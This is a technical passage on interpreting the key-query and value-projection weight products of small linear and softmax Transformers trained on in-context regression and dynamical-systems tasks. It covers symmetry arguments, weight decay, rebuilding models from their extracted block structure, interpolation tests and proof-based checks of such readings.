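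| Mean of the optimal diagonal, $1.66\,I$ | 1.16 |
| Zero, so the prediction is always 0 | 1.25 |

Averaging the diagonal removes nearly all of the layer's benefit, although a well-chosen single number would have kept most of it. The mean weights both coordinates equally, but the first coordinate accounts for most of the label's variance, and its coefficient has doubled. As shown above, the same averaging could do no harm if the variances were equal.

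A block can have equal diagonal entries without being a multiple of the identity. If the directions of high and low variance lie at 45 degrees to the axes, the optimal block has 1.66 in both diagonal entries and −0.84 in both off-diagonal entries, so the preconditioner is visible only in the off-diagonal entries.

The preconditioner is also fitted to the training inputs. If the two variances are swapped at test time, the optimal block from the example has an expected error of 3.82, three times worse than always predicting zero. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that trained linear layers are brittle in this way, even after training on contexts with many different input distributions. In their experiments, larger nonlinear Transformers were more robust.

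Mahankali and colleagues study a variant in which the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the task vector has covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. Rescaling the inputs to equal variance gives the standard problem, where the block is $cI$ by symmetry. Undoing the rescaling then gives $c\,\Sigma^{-1}$.

### Changing the dynamics

In an appendix to their dynamical-systems paper, von Oswald and colleagues change how they choose the transition matrix. These experiments work as controls for the symmetry argument, though the appendix doesn't present them that way.

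The clean blocks don't depend on the dynamics being orthogonal. One experiment used contracting dynamics instead, with transition matrices that had Gaussian entries and eigenvalues restricted to between 0.3 and 0.9. About 2% of the sequences still reached very large values, which the experimenters clipped to between −2 and 2. The trained single layer again matched one step of gradient descent, and its weights were about as clean as before. The symmetry argument predicts this, because restricting the eigenvalues treats all directions alike and clipping respects sign flips and swaps of coordinates.

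In the other experiment, every sequence followed the same orthogonal matrix $W^*$, and only the starting state varied. The weights were less structured and harder to interpret. A single layer did far better than one gradient step, and the models predicted with very low error even near the start of a sequence, which suggests that they had stored $W^*$ in their weights.

The symmetry argument gives a more specific prediction for this case. The only rotations that leave the data unchanged are now those that commute with $W^*$, and a block proportional to $W^*$ is also unchanged by all of them. Such a block would look like noise on a heat map and have a block coefficient close to zero. Checking whether the trained blocks commute with $W^*$ would test the prediction.

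Fixing the matrix breaks the symmetry and also removes any need to learn $W^*$ from the context, so we can't tell from the experiment which change spoiled the pattern. A control that separates the two would fix $W^* = I$ for all sequences. This keeps the full symmetry but leaves nothing to infer, so by the symmetry argument, we would expect identity blocks even in a model that does no in-context learning. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also mention an earlier finding that both products are close to multiples of the identity in trained vision Transformers, whose data was not designed to be rotationally symmetric. An identity block alone is therefore poor evidence for any particular algorithm.

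A partly symmetric task distribution should still give the blocks some structure. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context*, a 2026 conference paper, analyzes linear attention trained on regression tasks with low-rank structure. If all task vectors lie in one fixed subspace, the remaining symmetries are the rotations that map that subspace to itself, and the argument allows two coefficients, one inside the subspace and one outside it. The paper also finds that random fluctuations in a finite training set act as an implicit regularizer. A finite set of tasks is never perfectly symmetric, so the blocks should deviate somewhat from multiples of the identity even when the underlying distribution is fully symmetric.

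### Why the separate heads come out clean

Symmetry constrains only the sum $U = \sum_h v_h U_h$, and blended heads can produce the same sum as clean ones. The single-layer models of von Oswald and colleagues have two heads and their deeper models have four, so something other than symmetry must have kept each head clean.

Whether the blocks become multiples of the identity depends partly on how training proceeds from small weights. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the same layer. In one, each head's key-query product is a single trainable matrix, as in most theoretical work, while in the other $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are separate, as in real Transformers.

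With merged matrices, the layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose input features are products of three numbers from the context. Under gradient flow, the equation for each head has the form

$$\tau\,\frac{dU_h}{dt} = v_h\,G(t)$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of training and $G(t)$ is the same matrix for all heads. When the inputs have equal variances and the initial weights are close to zero, $G$ starts near the identity and stays near a multiple of it. Every head therefore accumulates a multiple of the identity on top of its random starting values. The loss stays on a plateau for a long time and then drops once. For vanishingly small initial weights, Zhang, Singh and colleagues solve the equations exactly and find the prediction $\sigma(t)\,\beta^\top x_q$, where $\sigma(t)$ is an S-shaped curve. The identity pattern is there from the beginning and only gets stronger. (In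 softmax models trained on linear regression, He and colleagues likewise saw the diagonal pattern appear early and persist.)

In this account, the clutter in a head's plot is mostly left over from initialization. Von Oswald and colleagues initialized the weights of their constructed-token models with a variance of 0.0002. With a key size of 20, a typical entry of the key-query product then starts with a magnitude of about 0.0009, far too small to see next to an ordinary block coefficient.

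Separate key and query matrices can lead to a very different result. Zhang, Singh and colleagues concentrate on heads with a key size of one, whose key-query block has rank one and so can't resemble an identity matrix. During training, the loss then falls in a series of drops separated by plateaus. At each drop, another head aligns with an eigenvector of the input covariance, one of the directions along which the inputs vary independently. In their experiment with four input coordinates, four heads and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss fell in four steps. On the plateau after $m$ drops, the layer approximately performs regression restricted to the $m$ directions of greatest variance.

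At the end of training, the heads sum to the same preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues derived. Plots of the individual heads show no identity blocks, and the sum at an early checkpoint is still missing some directions. Larger key sizes shorten some of the plateaus. In the models of von Oswald and colleagues, the key size of 20 is large enough for one head to hold a complete identity block.

These results explain why one block becomes nonzero better than they explain why the others stay near zero. Zhang, Singh and colleagues set the unneeded entries to zero at the start and prove that gradient flow keeps them there. In an actual training run, those entries start at random values, so something has to keep them small or shrink them to zero.

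### Weight decay

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is the obvious candidate. Its simplest form adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|W_K\|^2 + \|W_Q\|^2\big)$ to the loss, and likewise for $P$ and $W_V$. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, show that the effect on the products is to penalize their nuclear norm, the sum of their singular values:

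$$\tfrac12\big(\|W_K\|^2 + \|W_Q\|^2\big) \;\ge\; \|W_K^\top W_Q\|_*$$

Each singular value $s$ of the product comes from a factor $a$ in one matrix and a factor $b$ in the other, with $ab = s$. The penalty $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is smallest when $a = b = \sqrt{s}$, where it equals $s$. This minimum is linear in $s$ rather than quadratic, and penalties of this kind push small singular values all the way to zero.

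Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the two penalized losses have matching local minima, as long as the product's rank stays within the limit set by the key size. They also prove that under gradient flow, if the weights stay bounded, the difference between the two losses shrinks exponentially. The product is therefore pushed towards low rank well before training ends.

They show that in a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a singular value $s$ ends up at $s - \lambda$ if it is larger than $\lambda$, and at zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.3$, singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.7, 0.2 and 0. If the network had one trainable matrix instead of a product of two, the same penalty would divide each singular value by 1.3 and leave the rank unchanged. Theoretical models with a merged key-query matrix therefore do not show this effect, even when they include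 weight decay. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), for instance, puts its penalty on a single merged matrix and fixes the value matrix to the identity.

If attention layers behave roughly like the linear network, weight decay should make the plots tidier. An identity block has equal singular values, so they survive or disappear together, while scattered small entries disappear first. The nuclear norm penalty doesn't change under rotation, so it doesn't disturb the symmetry. But decay can also delete weak structure that the model would otherwise have used, and it makes the surviving coefficients somewhat too small.

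Weight decay can also affect how heads divide the work. In linear attention, scaling one of a head's two products up and the other down by the same factor leaves its output unchanged, and the smallest penalty over all such rescalings is $2\lambda\sqrt{|v_h|\,\|U_h\|_*}$. Suppose the layer has to implement $U = \eta I$. One head can do this with a penalty of $2\lambda\sqrt{\eta d}$. Splitting the work equally between two heads raises the total penalty by about 41%, whether each head takes all directions at half strength or half the directions at full strength. Among all ways of computing the same function, a single head whose block is a multiple of the identity has the smallest penalty, provided that its key size is at least $d$.

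It is uncertain how much of this happens in the published models. Von Oswald and colleagues used both small initial weights and a weight decay of 0.1 in all their constructed-token models, so the two causes can't be separated in their plots. They also trained with AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient step, and Kobayashi and colleagues derive the equivalence for AdamW only under simplifying assumptions. However, in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, stronger decay on the attention weights gave products of lower rank, both in a two-layer attention-only model that had to recall which token followed another earlier in the sequence and in a language model with 125 million parameters.

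The evidence for larger language models is mixed. Kobayashi and colleagues report that a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, noticeably reduced the rank in their 125-million-parameter model. They also found that the nuclear norm in the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model almost equals its upper bound, as one would expect if decay had acted on the products. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a more modern training set-up and confirms that rank falls steadily as decay increases. At the default strength, however, the attention products were close to full rank, and it took a decay of 1.0 to roughly halve the rank of the key-query product.

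## Rebuilding the model from the structure read off, and testing it

To test a sufficiency claim, one deletes every entry that the reading ignores and runs what is left. Von Oswald and colleagues do this for the linear models in their dynamical-systems work. They call the result CompressedAlg-d, where d is the number of layers. (In the first version of the paper it was RevAlg-d, a "reverse-engineered algorithm". The newer name claims less.)

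### The procedure

1. Train a model and compute both products for every head in every layer.
2. Cut each 40 × 40 product into a four-by-four grid of blocks and take the mean of each block's diagonal.
3. Build new products in which every block is the identity times its mean, with zeros everywhere else.
4. Run this rebuilt model on test sequences and record its loss.
5. Train again from the same initial weights. During this second run, average the rebuilt products with the current trained ones, half and half, and record the test loss of the mixture. This is the *interpolation test*.
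6. Repeat everything for five random seeds.

The coefficients are not fitted to the task. If they were, a low loss would show only that some model made of identity blocks can solve the task, not that the trained model is one.

For a product $M$ with $n$-dimensional channels, steps 2 and 3 split the matrix into two parts:

$$M = a \otimes I_n + R, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}(M_{ij})$$

$M_{ij}$ is the block in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, $a \otimes I_n$ is the grid whose blocks are copies of the identity scaled by $a_{ij}$, and $R$ is everything the reading leaves out. Among all products made of scaled identity blocks, $a \otimes I_n$ has the smallest sum of squared differences from $M$, but it may not be the closest in behaviour. In the earlier example with unequal input variances, averaging the diagonal removed nearly all of the layer's benefit.

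### Why the test averages products

Von Oswald and colleagues average the products because the separate matrices are not unique. For example, a head with $W_K = W_Q = I$ attends exactly like one with $W_K = W_Q = -I$. Averaging these two heads' matrices gives zero, which produces a head that does nothing, while averaging their products gives $I$. The reading also specifies only products, so the rebuilt model has no separate $W_K$ or $W_Q$ to average.

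The products of a linear model leave scale, head order and blending arbitrary, so averaging two models trained from different seeds could fail even if they compute the same function. Restarting training from the same initial weights avoids this problem.

It also makes the test easier to pass. If the second run ends where the first one did, the final mixture has products $a \otimes I_n + \tfrac12 R$. This mixture keeps all of the structure and half of $R$, whereas the rebuilt model keeps none of $R$. The final interpolation therefore adds little evidence beyond the loss in step 4.

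### Results for the dynamical systems

The six-layer models have four heads per layer and train on sequences of 50 observations. During training, their test loss converges to that of the rebuilt model, and von Oswald and colleagues describe the interpolation as almost lossless in the first version of the paper. They plot the test losses as curves averaged over the five seeds, with bands for the standard deviation. They don't print the loss values, so a gap too small to see in the plot could remain.

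Because they knew which algorithm to expect from a single layer, they could also put the coefficients into a hard-coded gradient step and measure its loss directly. They also compared the trained layer with one tuned gradient step at each position in the sequence. The two error curves agree even where the algorithm does badly, and neither falls steadily as the context grows. This agreement is better evidence that the layer implements the algorithm than a match in average error would be.

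The reduction from 3,200 parameters per head to 16 is impressive, but it is unclear how the 16 were counted. The figure of 3,200 fits two products of 40 × 40 entries, but two four-by-four grids of blocks allow 32 coefficients. Half of the blocks might be zero, or the count of 16 might cover only one of the products. The difference hardly affects the argument, since 32 coefficients would still be only 1% of the entries. Across all 24 heads, either 384 or 768 coefficients would replace 76,800 entries.

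The rebuilt models have a key size of 40, while the probed models have a key size of 20. The evidence that a few coefficients suffice therefore comes from different models than the evidence that the activations contain the quantities of an optimization algorithm. The two sets of models may well work the same way, but the smaller key size puts a tighter limit on the rank of W_K^T W_Q, so the heads in the probed models could split the computation differently.

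The model also clips activations to between −4 and 4. Without clipping, the output is a polynomial of degree $3^6 = 729$ in the input, and a small early error could grow enormously. If the rebuilt model uses the same clipping, each coordinate stays within that range. The matching loss is therefore evidence about the clipped model, and the losses might not match without clipping.

### A reference that doesn't come from the trained weights

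CompressedAlg-d takes its coefficients from the model it is supposed to explain, so it can support the claim that the extracted structure is sufficient to reproduce the model's behavior, but not a claim about which algorithm the model implements. In their 2023 regression work, von Oswald and colleagues interpolated between the trained weights and weights they had derived by hand for one step of gradient descent. The midpoint of this interpolation is a real test because two models can both have a low loss yet use their weights so differently that their average fails.

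For a single layer, the trained model, the gradient step and their average had the same loss across several problem sizes, with the number of examples always equal to the input dimension. The predictions also aligned almost perfectly, as did the linear models that each method implicitly fits to the context.

The three losses still agreed when inputs were drawn from ranges between half and twice the size used in training. This test is weaker than it looks. The labels have no noise, so scaling the inputs by $\alpha$ scales every token by $\alpha$. A linear head without biases then multiplies its output by $\alpha^3$, and so does a gradient step from zero with a fixed learning rate. If the two give the same outputs at one scale, they must do so at every scale. Changing the *shape* of the input distribution, for example by giving some coordinates more variance than others, would reveal more.

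Interpolation also worked for models that repeat one layer, but only for some seeds when each layer had its own weights. Such a failure is hard to interpret. Suppose two linear heads are identical except that one has its value-projection product multiplied by $s$ and its key-query product divided by $s$. Averaging their products multiplies the head's output by

$$\frac{1+s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+1/s}{2} = \frac{2 + s + 1/s}{4}$$

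For $s = 4$ the output is 56% too large, and for $s = -1$ it is zero, even though both parents compute the same function. The rescaling described earlier removes this factor within a layer but not across layers. A rise in loss at the midpoint might therefore mean that the model uses a different algorithm, or only that the correction was incomplete.

### What a matching loss can hide

Two models can have the same average loss and different outputs. In the standard regression problem with ten examples and ten input coordinates, the best block coefficient is 10/21, or about 0.476. The expected loss is a quadratic function of the coefficient, so 0.376 and 0.576 give the same loss, about 5.45. But the second model's predictions are 53% larger than the first's on every input, and the mean squared difference between them is 0.84. If the models differ only in this coefficient, interpolating between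 them doesn't reveal the difference either, because the midpoint is the optimum and its loss of 5.24 is lower than that of both models.

The remedy is to compare the trained and rebuilt models' predictions at each position of each sequence. The mean squared difference between them is no harder to compute than the loss, and it is zero only if the predictions agree on the whole test set.

If the trained model is only slightly better than one that always predicts zero, almost any rebuilt model will have a loss close to the trained model's. One useful measure is therefore the share of the trained model's improvement over this trivial predictor that the rebuilt model retains. Another control is to delete or swap some of the coefficients and rebuild the model. If the loss hardly changes, the test couldn't have detected a wrong reading of the corresponding blocks.

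Testing only the midpoint leaves most of the path between two models unchecked. In a six-layer linear model without clipping, the output is a polynomial of degree 728 in the mixing weight, so good results at both ends and the midpoint don't rule out poor ones elsewhere. Evaluating twenty points along the line instead of one takes little extra compute.

The choice of test data is a bigger problem. Consider a ten-dimensional key-query block with 1 on the diagonal and 0.02 everywhere else. For two independent random vectors, the small entries change the score by about 6% of its typical size. If both vectors consist entirely of ones, the small entries' contributions all have the same sign and add 18%. Entries that have little effect on the training distribution can therefore matter on other inputs. Sequence length could have a similar effect, because linear attention sums contributions from all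 earlier tokens without normalizing them, and these sums can be much larger with 200 observations than with the 50 used in training.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified trained Transformers with common interpretability tools and checked whether the simplified versions still behaved like the originals on unfamiliar kinds of input.

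The main task was to predict closing brackets in balanced strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had two layers, with softmax attention and one head per layer, and were trained on 200,000 strings. One test set combined familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets with new bracket types, and others contained new arrangements or deeper nesting. The original models were perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. Their first layer computes the nesting depth, and the second uses it to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket.

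The researchers simplified that second layer by projecting its keys and queries onto a few principal directions, replacing each key and query with the nearest of a small set of cluster centres, or giving all the attention to the highest-scoring token. With projection onto four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, which the original handled almost perfectly, the simplified model deviated considerably, so someone who trusted it would have underestimated the original. An eight-direction version also failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

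A simplification can mislead even when it doesn't depend on data. Giving all the attention to one token matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly *more* accurate than the original. So a simplification can make the model look either less or more accurate than it is, and passing one test on unfamiliar data doesn't guarantee that it will pass another. The training data might still explain the failures of the simplifications that use directions and cluster centres, which came from 1,000 training sequences. That criticism wouldn't apply to CompressedAlg-d, which uses only weights.

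Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java functions to predict the next character. They simplified one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The largest effect came from simplifying one head that appears to find earlier occurrences of a word and copy what followed. With this head simplified, the model made the same prediction as the original on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in the unseen languages.

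The rebuilt dynamical-systems models might not fail in the same way as the models in these experiments, because the tasks and the type of simplification are different. But Friedman and colleagues changed only one component at a time, and they warn that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps. CompressedAlg-d replaces every product in the model at once. One informative test would be to train a model on orthogonal dynamics, rebuild it, and compare the original and rebuilt models on contracting dynamics.

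### From a reading to a proved bound

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns a reading of the weights into a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible input, not just a finite set of test sequences. This is the strictest test described here, but so far it has been applied only to a very simple task.

The model receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with a single softmax head and no biases, and it represents each token as a 32-dimensional vector. Gross and colleagues trained it from 151 random seeds and reached an average accuracy of 0.9992. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so they could also run the model on all of them and check every bound against the true accuracy.

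The embeddings are learned, so the researchers extend the products with the embedding and output matrices, as Elhage and colleagues did for words. This gives 64 × 64 matrices whose rows and columns stand for the numbers themselves. The key-query matrix is now very nearly rank one rather than an identity, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13. The vector on the query side is almost constant, so the current token hardly affects the score. The vector on the key side rises steadily with the number. Each increase of 1 in the attended number adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4.

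The extended value-projection matrix resembles an identity matrix. Its diagonal entries are on average about 22 larger than its off-diagonal entries, so the head raises the output score of whatever number it attends to. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four inputs are that small in roughly one sequence in 7,000. The head appears to attend to the largest number and copy it.

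A conventional test of this reading would remove the parts of the model it doesn't explain. For example, setting the position-dependent part of the scores to zero changes the average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Gross and colleagues use a stricter test. They assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would lower the model's accuracy most, and count only the sequences that the model must still get right. A program calculates this number from the weights, and a separate proof shows that the result can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

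Understanding the weights better shortens the calculation. Without any understanding of them, one has to run the model on every input. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, and the table shows some of them with the guaranteed accuracy averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Work grows with vocabulary size $v$ as | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $v^5$ | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
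| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | $v^3$ | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Use more of the reading | $v^2$ | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Also approximate the key-query matrix by low rank | $v^2$ | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
| Approximate the direct path by low rank as well | $v^2$ | 0.610 | $2^{21}$ |

(The direct path is the route by which the current token reaches the output without passing through the head.)

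The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Even shorter proofs guarantee much less. The model's actual accuracy is the same whichever proof is used, so the gap between 0.61 and 0.9992 measures how much the worst-case assumptions lower the guarantee.

A rough calculation shows why the entries of the direct path weaken the proof so much. Suppose the inputs are 40, 39, 39 and 39. About 53% of the attention goes to 40 and the rest is split among the three copies of 39, so the head raises the output score for 40 above the score for 39 by only about 1.5. The entries of the direct path have an average size of 2.5, which is larger than that margin. They have a negligible effect on the trained model's performance, but a proof that allows them to take their worst values can't guarantee a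 correct answer on this sequence.

The second singular value is about 600 times smaller than the first, but it can still weaken the accuracy guarantee. Scores are divided by $\sqrt{32}$, so a remainder with a largest singular value of 13 could change the difference between two scores by up to $13\sqrt2/\sqrt{32} \approx 3.3$. That is more than the score advantage a number has over one that is two smaller. A version of the low-rank proof that relies on the singular value decomposition alone guarantees an accuracy of only 0.284.

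Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of small, structureless errors as the main obstacle to their method. A six-layer linear model with four heads per layer would have such errors in 48 products, each feeding into later layers, so a useful worst-case bound for it still seems distant. A high bound alone doesn't show understanding, because running the model on every input gives the highest bound without requiring any understanding. A reading shows understanding when it makes the proof much shorter while keeping the bound high.

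### A checklist for judging a reading

1. **Conventions.** Has someone checked the transpose, scale and sign against the running model, and marked the entries that can't affect the output?
2. **Rebuild.** Does the model still work when every product is rebuilt at once, with no retraining?
3. **Baseline.** How much of the improvement over a trivial predictor survives, and does the loss rise when the coefficients are deliberately wrong?
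4. **Outputs.** Do the two models agree on individual inputs and positions, or only in average loss?
5. **Interpolation.** Does the loss stay low along the whole line, and did the reference come from the trained weights or from an independent derivation?
6. **New data.** Do the models still agree on inputs with a different shape, length or difficulty, including those on which the original fails?
7. **Same model.** Do the weight plots, the rebuild and the probes all come from models with the same architecture?
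8. **Remainder.** How large is the part left out, and how much damage could it do in the worst case?

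## Softmax attention and learned embeddings in small Transformers

The models with the cleanest weight products leave out most of a standard Transformer. A standard Transformer applies a softmax to its attention scores, maps its inputs into the residual stream with a learned matrix, and normalizes each token before every layer. It also follows each attention layer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token separately. When a model includes these parts, the two products alone no longer determine a layer's update, and a diagonal stripe on a heat map can mean several things.

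### What the softmax changes

Call a head's key-query product $A$ and its value-projection product $B$. If the head's scores are small, the exponential in the softmax is nearly a straight line, and expanding it to first order gives

$$\Delta e_t \;\approx\; B\,\bar e \;+\; B\,\hat\Sigma\,A\,e_t$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the tokens up to position $t$ and $\hat\Sigma$ is their covariance around that average. The second term is linear attention on centred tokens, with a mean in place of a sum. Readings of linear heads therefore carry over to softmax heads with small scores, except for the extra term $B\bar e$, which the head adds whatever the current token is.

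If the scores differ widely, nearly all the weight goes to the best-matching token, and the head's output is close to $B$ applied to that token's vector. The products alone don't determine whether a head does this, because the scores also depend on the lengths of the token vectors.

### Positive and negative heads in softmax regression

The one-layer regression models of He and colleagues isolate the effect of the softmax, because they have no learned embedding, normalization or MLP. Each token holds an input with five coordinates and a noisy label. The context has 40 examples, and training runs for 500,000 steps from a standard random initialization.

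In every trained head, the key-query block that links inputs to inputs is close to $\omega I$, and the only sizeable entry in the last row of the value-projection product is the one that carries the label, $\mu$. A head therefore computes a weighted average of the labels, with weights that depend on how similar each input is to the new one, and multiplies it by $\mu$. Statisticians call this kernel regression. With $H$ heads, the prediction is

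$$\hat y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mu_h \sum_{\ell} y_\ell\, \frac{\exp(\omega_h\, x_\ell^\top x_q)}{\sum_{m}\exp(\omega_h\, x_m^\top x_q)}$$

A model with one head learns $\omega \approx 0.52$ and $\mu \approx 1.42$. In a model with two heads, one head learns $\omega \approx 0.13$ and $\mu \approx 3.5$, and the other learns the same values with both signs reversed. The four-head model that He and colleagues describe makes the same predictions as the two-head model. It has one positive head, two negative heads that are together equivalent to one, and a "dummy" head whose relevant weights are near zero. Dummy heads appear only in some runs.

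The expansion above explains why the heads pair up. The positive head contributes $\mu\bar y$ plus a term proportional to $\omega$. The negative head contributes $-\mu\bar y$ plus the *same* term, because its two minus signs cancel. The average labels drop out, leaving

$$\hat y \;\approx\; \frac{2\mu\omega}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar x)^\top x_q$$

This is one step of gradient descent from zero on centred inputs, which He and colleagues call *debiased* gradient descent. Their theory gives a step size of $1/(1 + (1+\sigma^2)d/L)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $d$ the number of input coordinates. This formula gives 0.88 in this set-up, and the trained coefficients give $2 \times 3.5 \times 0.13 = 0.91$.

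A single head can't cancel the average label. To take the same step with $\omega = 0.13$, it would need $\mu \approx 7$. The average of 40 labels typically differs from zero by about 0.17, so the head would add an error of about 1.2 to labels whose typical size is about 1. It does better with a larger $\omega$, where it acts as a true kernel regressor rather than an approximate gradient step. Under He and colleagues' approximate loss, the best single head has an expected squared error of about 0.37 and the best pair about 0.22. Both errors include 0.10 from label noise, which no model can predict.

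### Why training finds the pair

He and colleagues analyse training on this approximate loss:

$$\tilde{\mathcal L} = 1 + \sigma^2 - 2\mu^\top\omega + \mu^\top\Big(\omega\omega^\top + \tfrac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\exp(d\,\omega\omega^\top)\Big)\mu$$

Here $\omega$ and $\mu$ are vectors with one entry per head, and the exponential acts on each entry of the matrix separately. The analysis assumes that the heads already have the diagonal pattern, because the pattern appears early in the experiments. It therefore explains the coefficients but not the pattern, which the symmetry of the data explains better.

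Early in training, the coefficients are small and only the lowest powers of $\omega$ matter. The term $-2\mu^\top\omega$ pushes $\mu_h$ in the direction of $\omega_h$ in each head, and vice versa, so the two end up with the same sign. The constant term of the exponential penalizes the square of $\sum_h \mu_h$, which drives the sum to zero and so removes the average label. Both effects slow once $\mu^\top\omega$ reaches the optimal step size.

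From then on, the higher powers of $\omega$ determine what happens. For a given step size and a given total size of the $\mu_h$, they add least to the loss when all active heads have the same $|\omega_h|$, because the even powers then cancel between positive and negative heads and the odd powers reach their lower bound.

With two heads, the approximate loss keeps falling as $\omega$ shrinks towards zero and $\mu$ grows to compensate, but only slightly. Going from $\omega = 0.13$ to the limit of zero lowers the loss by about 0.0001, and doubling $\omega$ raises it by about 0.002. He and colleagues accordingly report that the value of $\omega$ reached in training depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. A softmax head has a definite scale in principle, but for this pair of heads the scale is almost as arbitrary as in linear attention, so the size of either coefficient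 has little meaning apart from the product $2\mu\omega$.

The softmax models also keep improving when the context grows beyond the 40 examples used in training, whereas linear attention needs a correction factor that depends on context length. When the input coordinates have unequal variances or are correlated, the key-query blocks become preconditioners, as in linear models. When each example has several labels, the heads divide the labels if there are enough heads. If there are more labels than heads, but fewer than twice as many, individual heads handle several labels at once, so the heads can't be correctly described as having one function each.

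### A seven-layer model with learned embeddings

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained standard Transformers on their dynamical systems, with one ten-dimensional observation per token and no constructed channels. A learned matrix maps each observation into a 40-dimensional residual stream. Each model has seven layers, and each layer has four softmax heads of key size 20 and an MLP with 160 hidden units. LayerNorm precedes both the attention and the MLP in every layer.

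An appendix figure shows the products for all four heads in three of the layers after the first. According to the caption, both products have "diagonal structure", which presumably means a stripe along the main diagonal. The key size is half the width of the residual stream, so neither product can be a complete identity matrix, even if the stripe looks uniform.

A stripe here also means something different from a block in the linear models. A learned embedding would usually make blocks that link the current observation to the previous one look like noise, but a component proportional to the full identity would still be visible. The figure can therefore show heads that compare and copy whole tokens, but would probably miss heads that link separate channels.

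The hand-written gradient step consists entirely of links between separate channels, so the diagonal entries of W_K^T W_Q sum to zero, as do those of P W_V. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change these sums. As long as the channels stay orthogonal, a head that performs this step therefore can't have a diagonal stripe of entries that all share one sign in either product.

The stripes fit another operation better. If $A = cI$ and $B = -bI$, with $b$ and $c$ positive and small scores, the expansion gives

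$$\Delta e_t \approx -b\,\bar e - bc\,\hat\Sigma\, e_t$$

Such a head shrinks each token along the directions in which the context varies most. The multi-layer algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues derived theoretically does something similar in its preconditioning steps. Each step multiplies a running estimate by $S S^\top$, where the columns of $S$ are the past observations, and subtracts a multiple of the result. A rank-20 version of the head would shrink tokens along only some directions. The caption doesn't give the signs or sizes of the stripes, so this is only a plausible reading.

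Von Oswald and colleagues write that the structure "seems to be sufficient" to approximate, layer by layer, the next observation and the preconditioned input. They base this on probes and their theoretical construction. Sufficiency is still a conjecture for these models, because they didn't rebuild the softmax model from its diagonals, as they did with the linear models, and a probe can succeed because of information from the MLPs or the off-diagonal entries. A direct test would replace every product after the first layer with a low-rank multiple of the identity and run the model.

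These models may also have more noise left over from initialization in their plots than the linear models do, because they start from larger random weights and their weight decay is half as strong. A typical entry of the key-query product starts at about 0.011, compared with 0.0009 in the linear models.

### The first layer copies

The constructed tokens already contained both the current and the previous observation. In the standard models, the first layer has to combine the two, and several measurements show that it does.

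Averaged over 2,048 sequences, the first layer's attention falls almost entirely on the current and previous tokens. This pattern doesn't depend on the content of the sequence, so it must come largely from the positional encodings. The key-query product may leave out their contribution.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained linear decoders on the output of this layer. At position 50, a decoder recovers the observation from position 49 almost perfectly, but the error rises quickly for earlier observations. The gradient of the layer's output with respect to each input shows the same pattern.

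The number of copied observations changes with the task, which is stronger evidence than the copying alone. In one family of tasks, the system has a 15-dimensional hidden state and the model sees only five numbers at a time, so without noise it needs at least three successive observations to determine the state. Models trained on these tasks make the four preceding observations decodable from the current token, and the copies become clearer as the embedding gets wider.

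### Replacing softmax layers with linear ones

The small-score expansion applies to the later layers only if they operate in that regime. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train a softmax Transformer on observations with 4, 6, 10, 20, 40 or 60 dimensions, with a context four times as long as the dimension.
2. Record what goes into and comes out of one attention layer on new sequences.
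3. Train a linear attention layer to reproduce those outputs from the same inputs, a process called distillation.
4. Put the linear layer in place of the softmax layer, leave everything else alone, and compare the test loss with the original.

From the second layer on, the replacement becomes more accurate as the dimension grows, and for large dimensions the loss barely changes. The replacement never fits the first layer well, as one would expect if that layer copies particular tokens, since copying requires concentrated attention.

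The trend with dimension is also relevant to a rival explanation of in-context learning, in which the model finds the past observation most similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed it. This strategy requires concentrated attention in the later layers and works only if close matches exist. The best match to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 among 16 random directions in four dimensions, but only about 0.35 among 240 random directions in 60 dimensions. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the error of softmax kernel regression, a soft version of this matching strategy, grows with dimension, while that of least squares barely changes. The later layers are therefore closest to linear on the high-dimensional tasks, where matching works worst.

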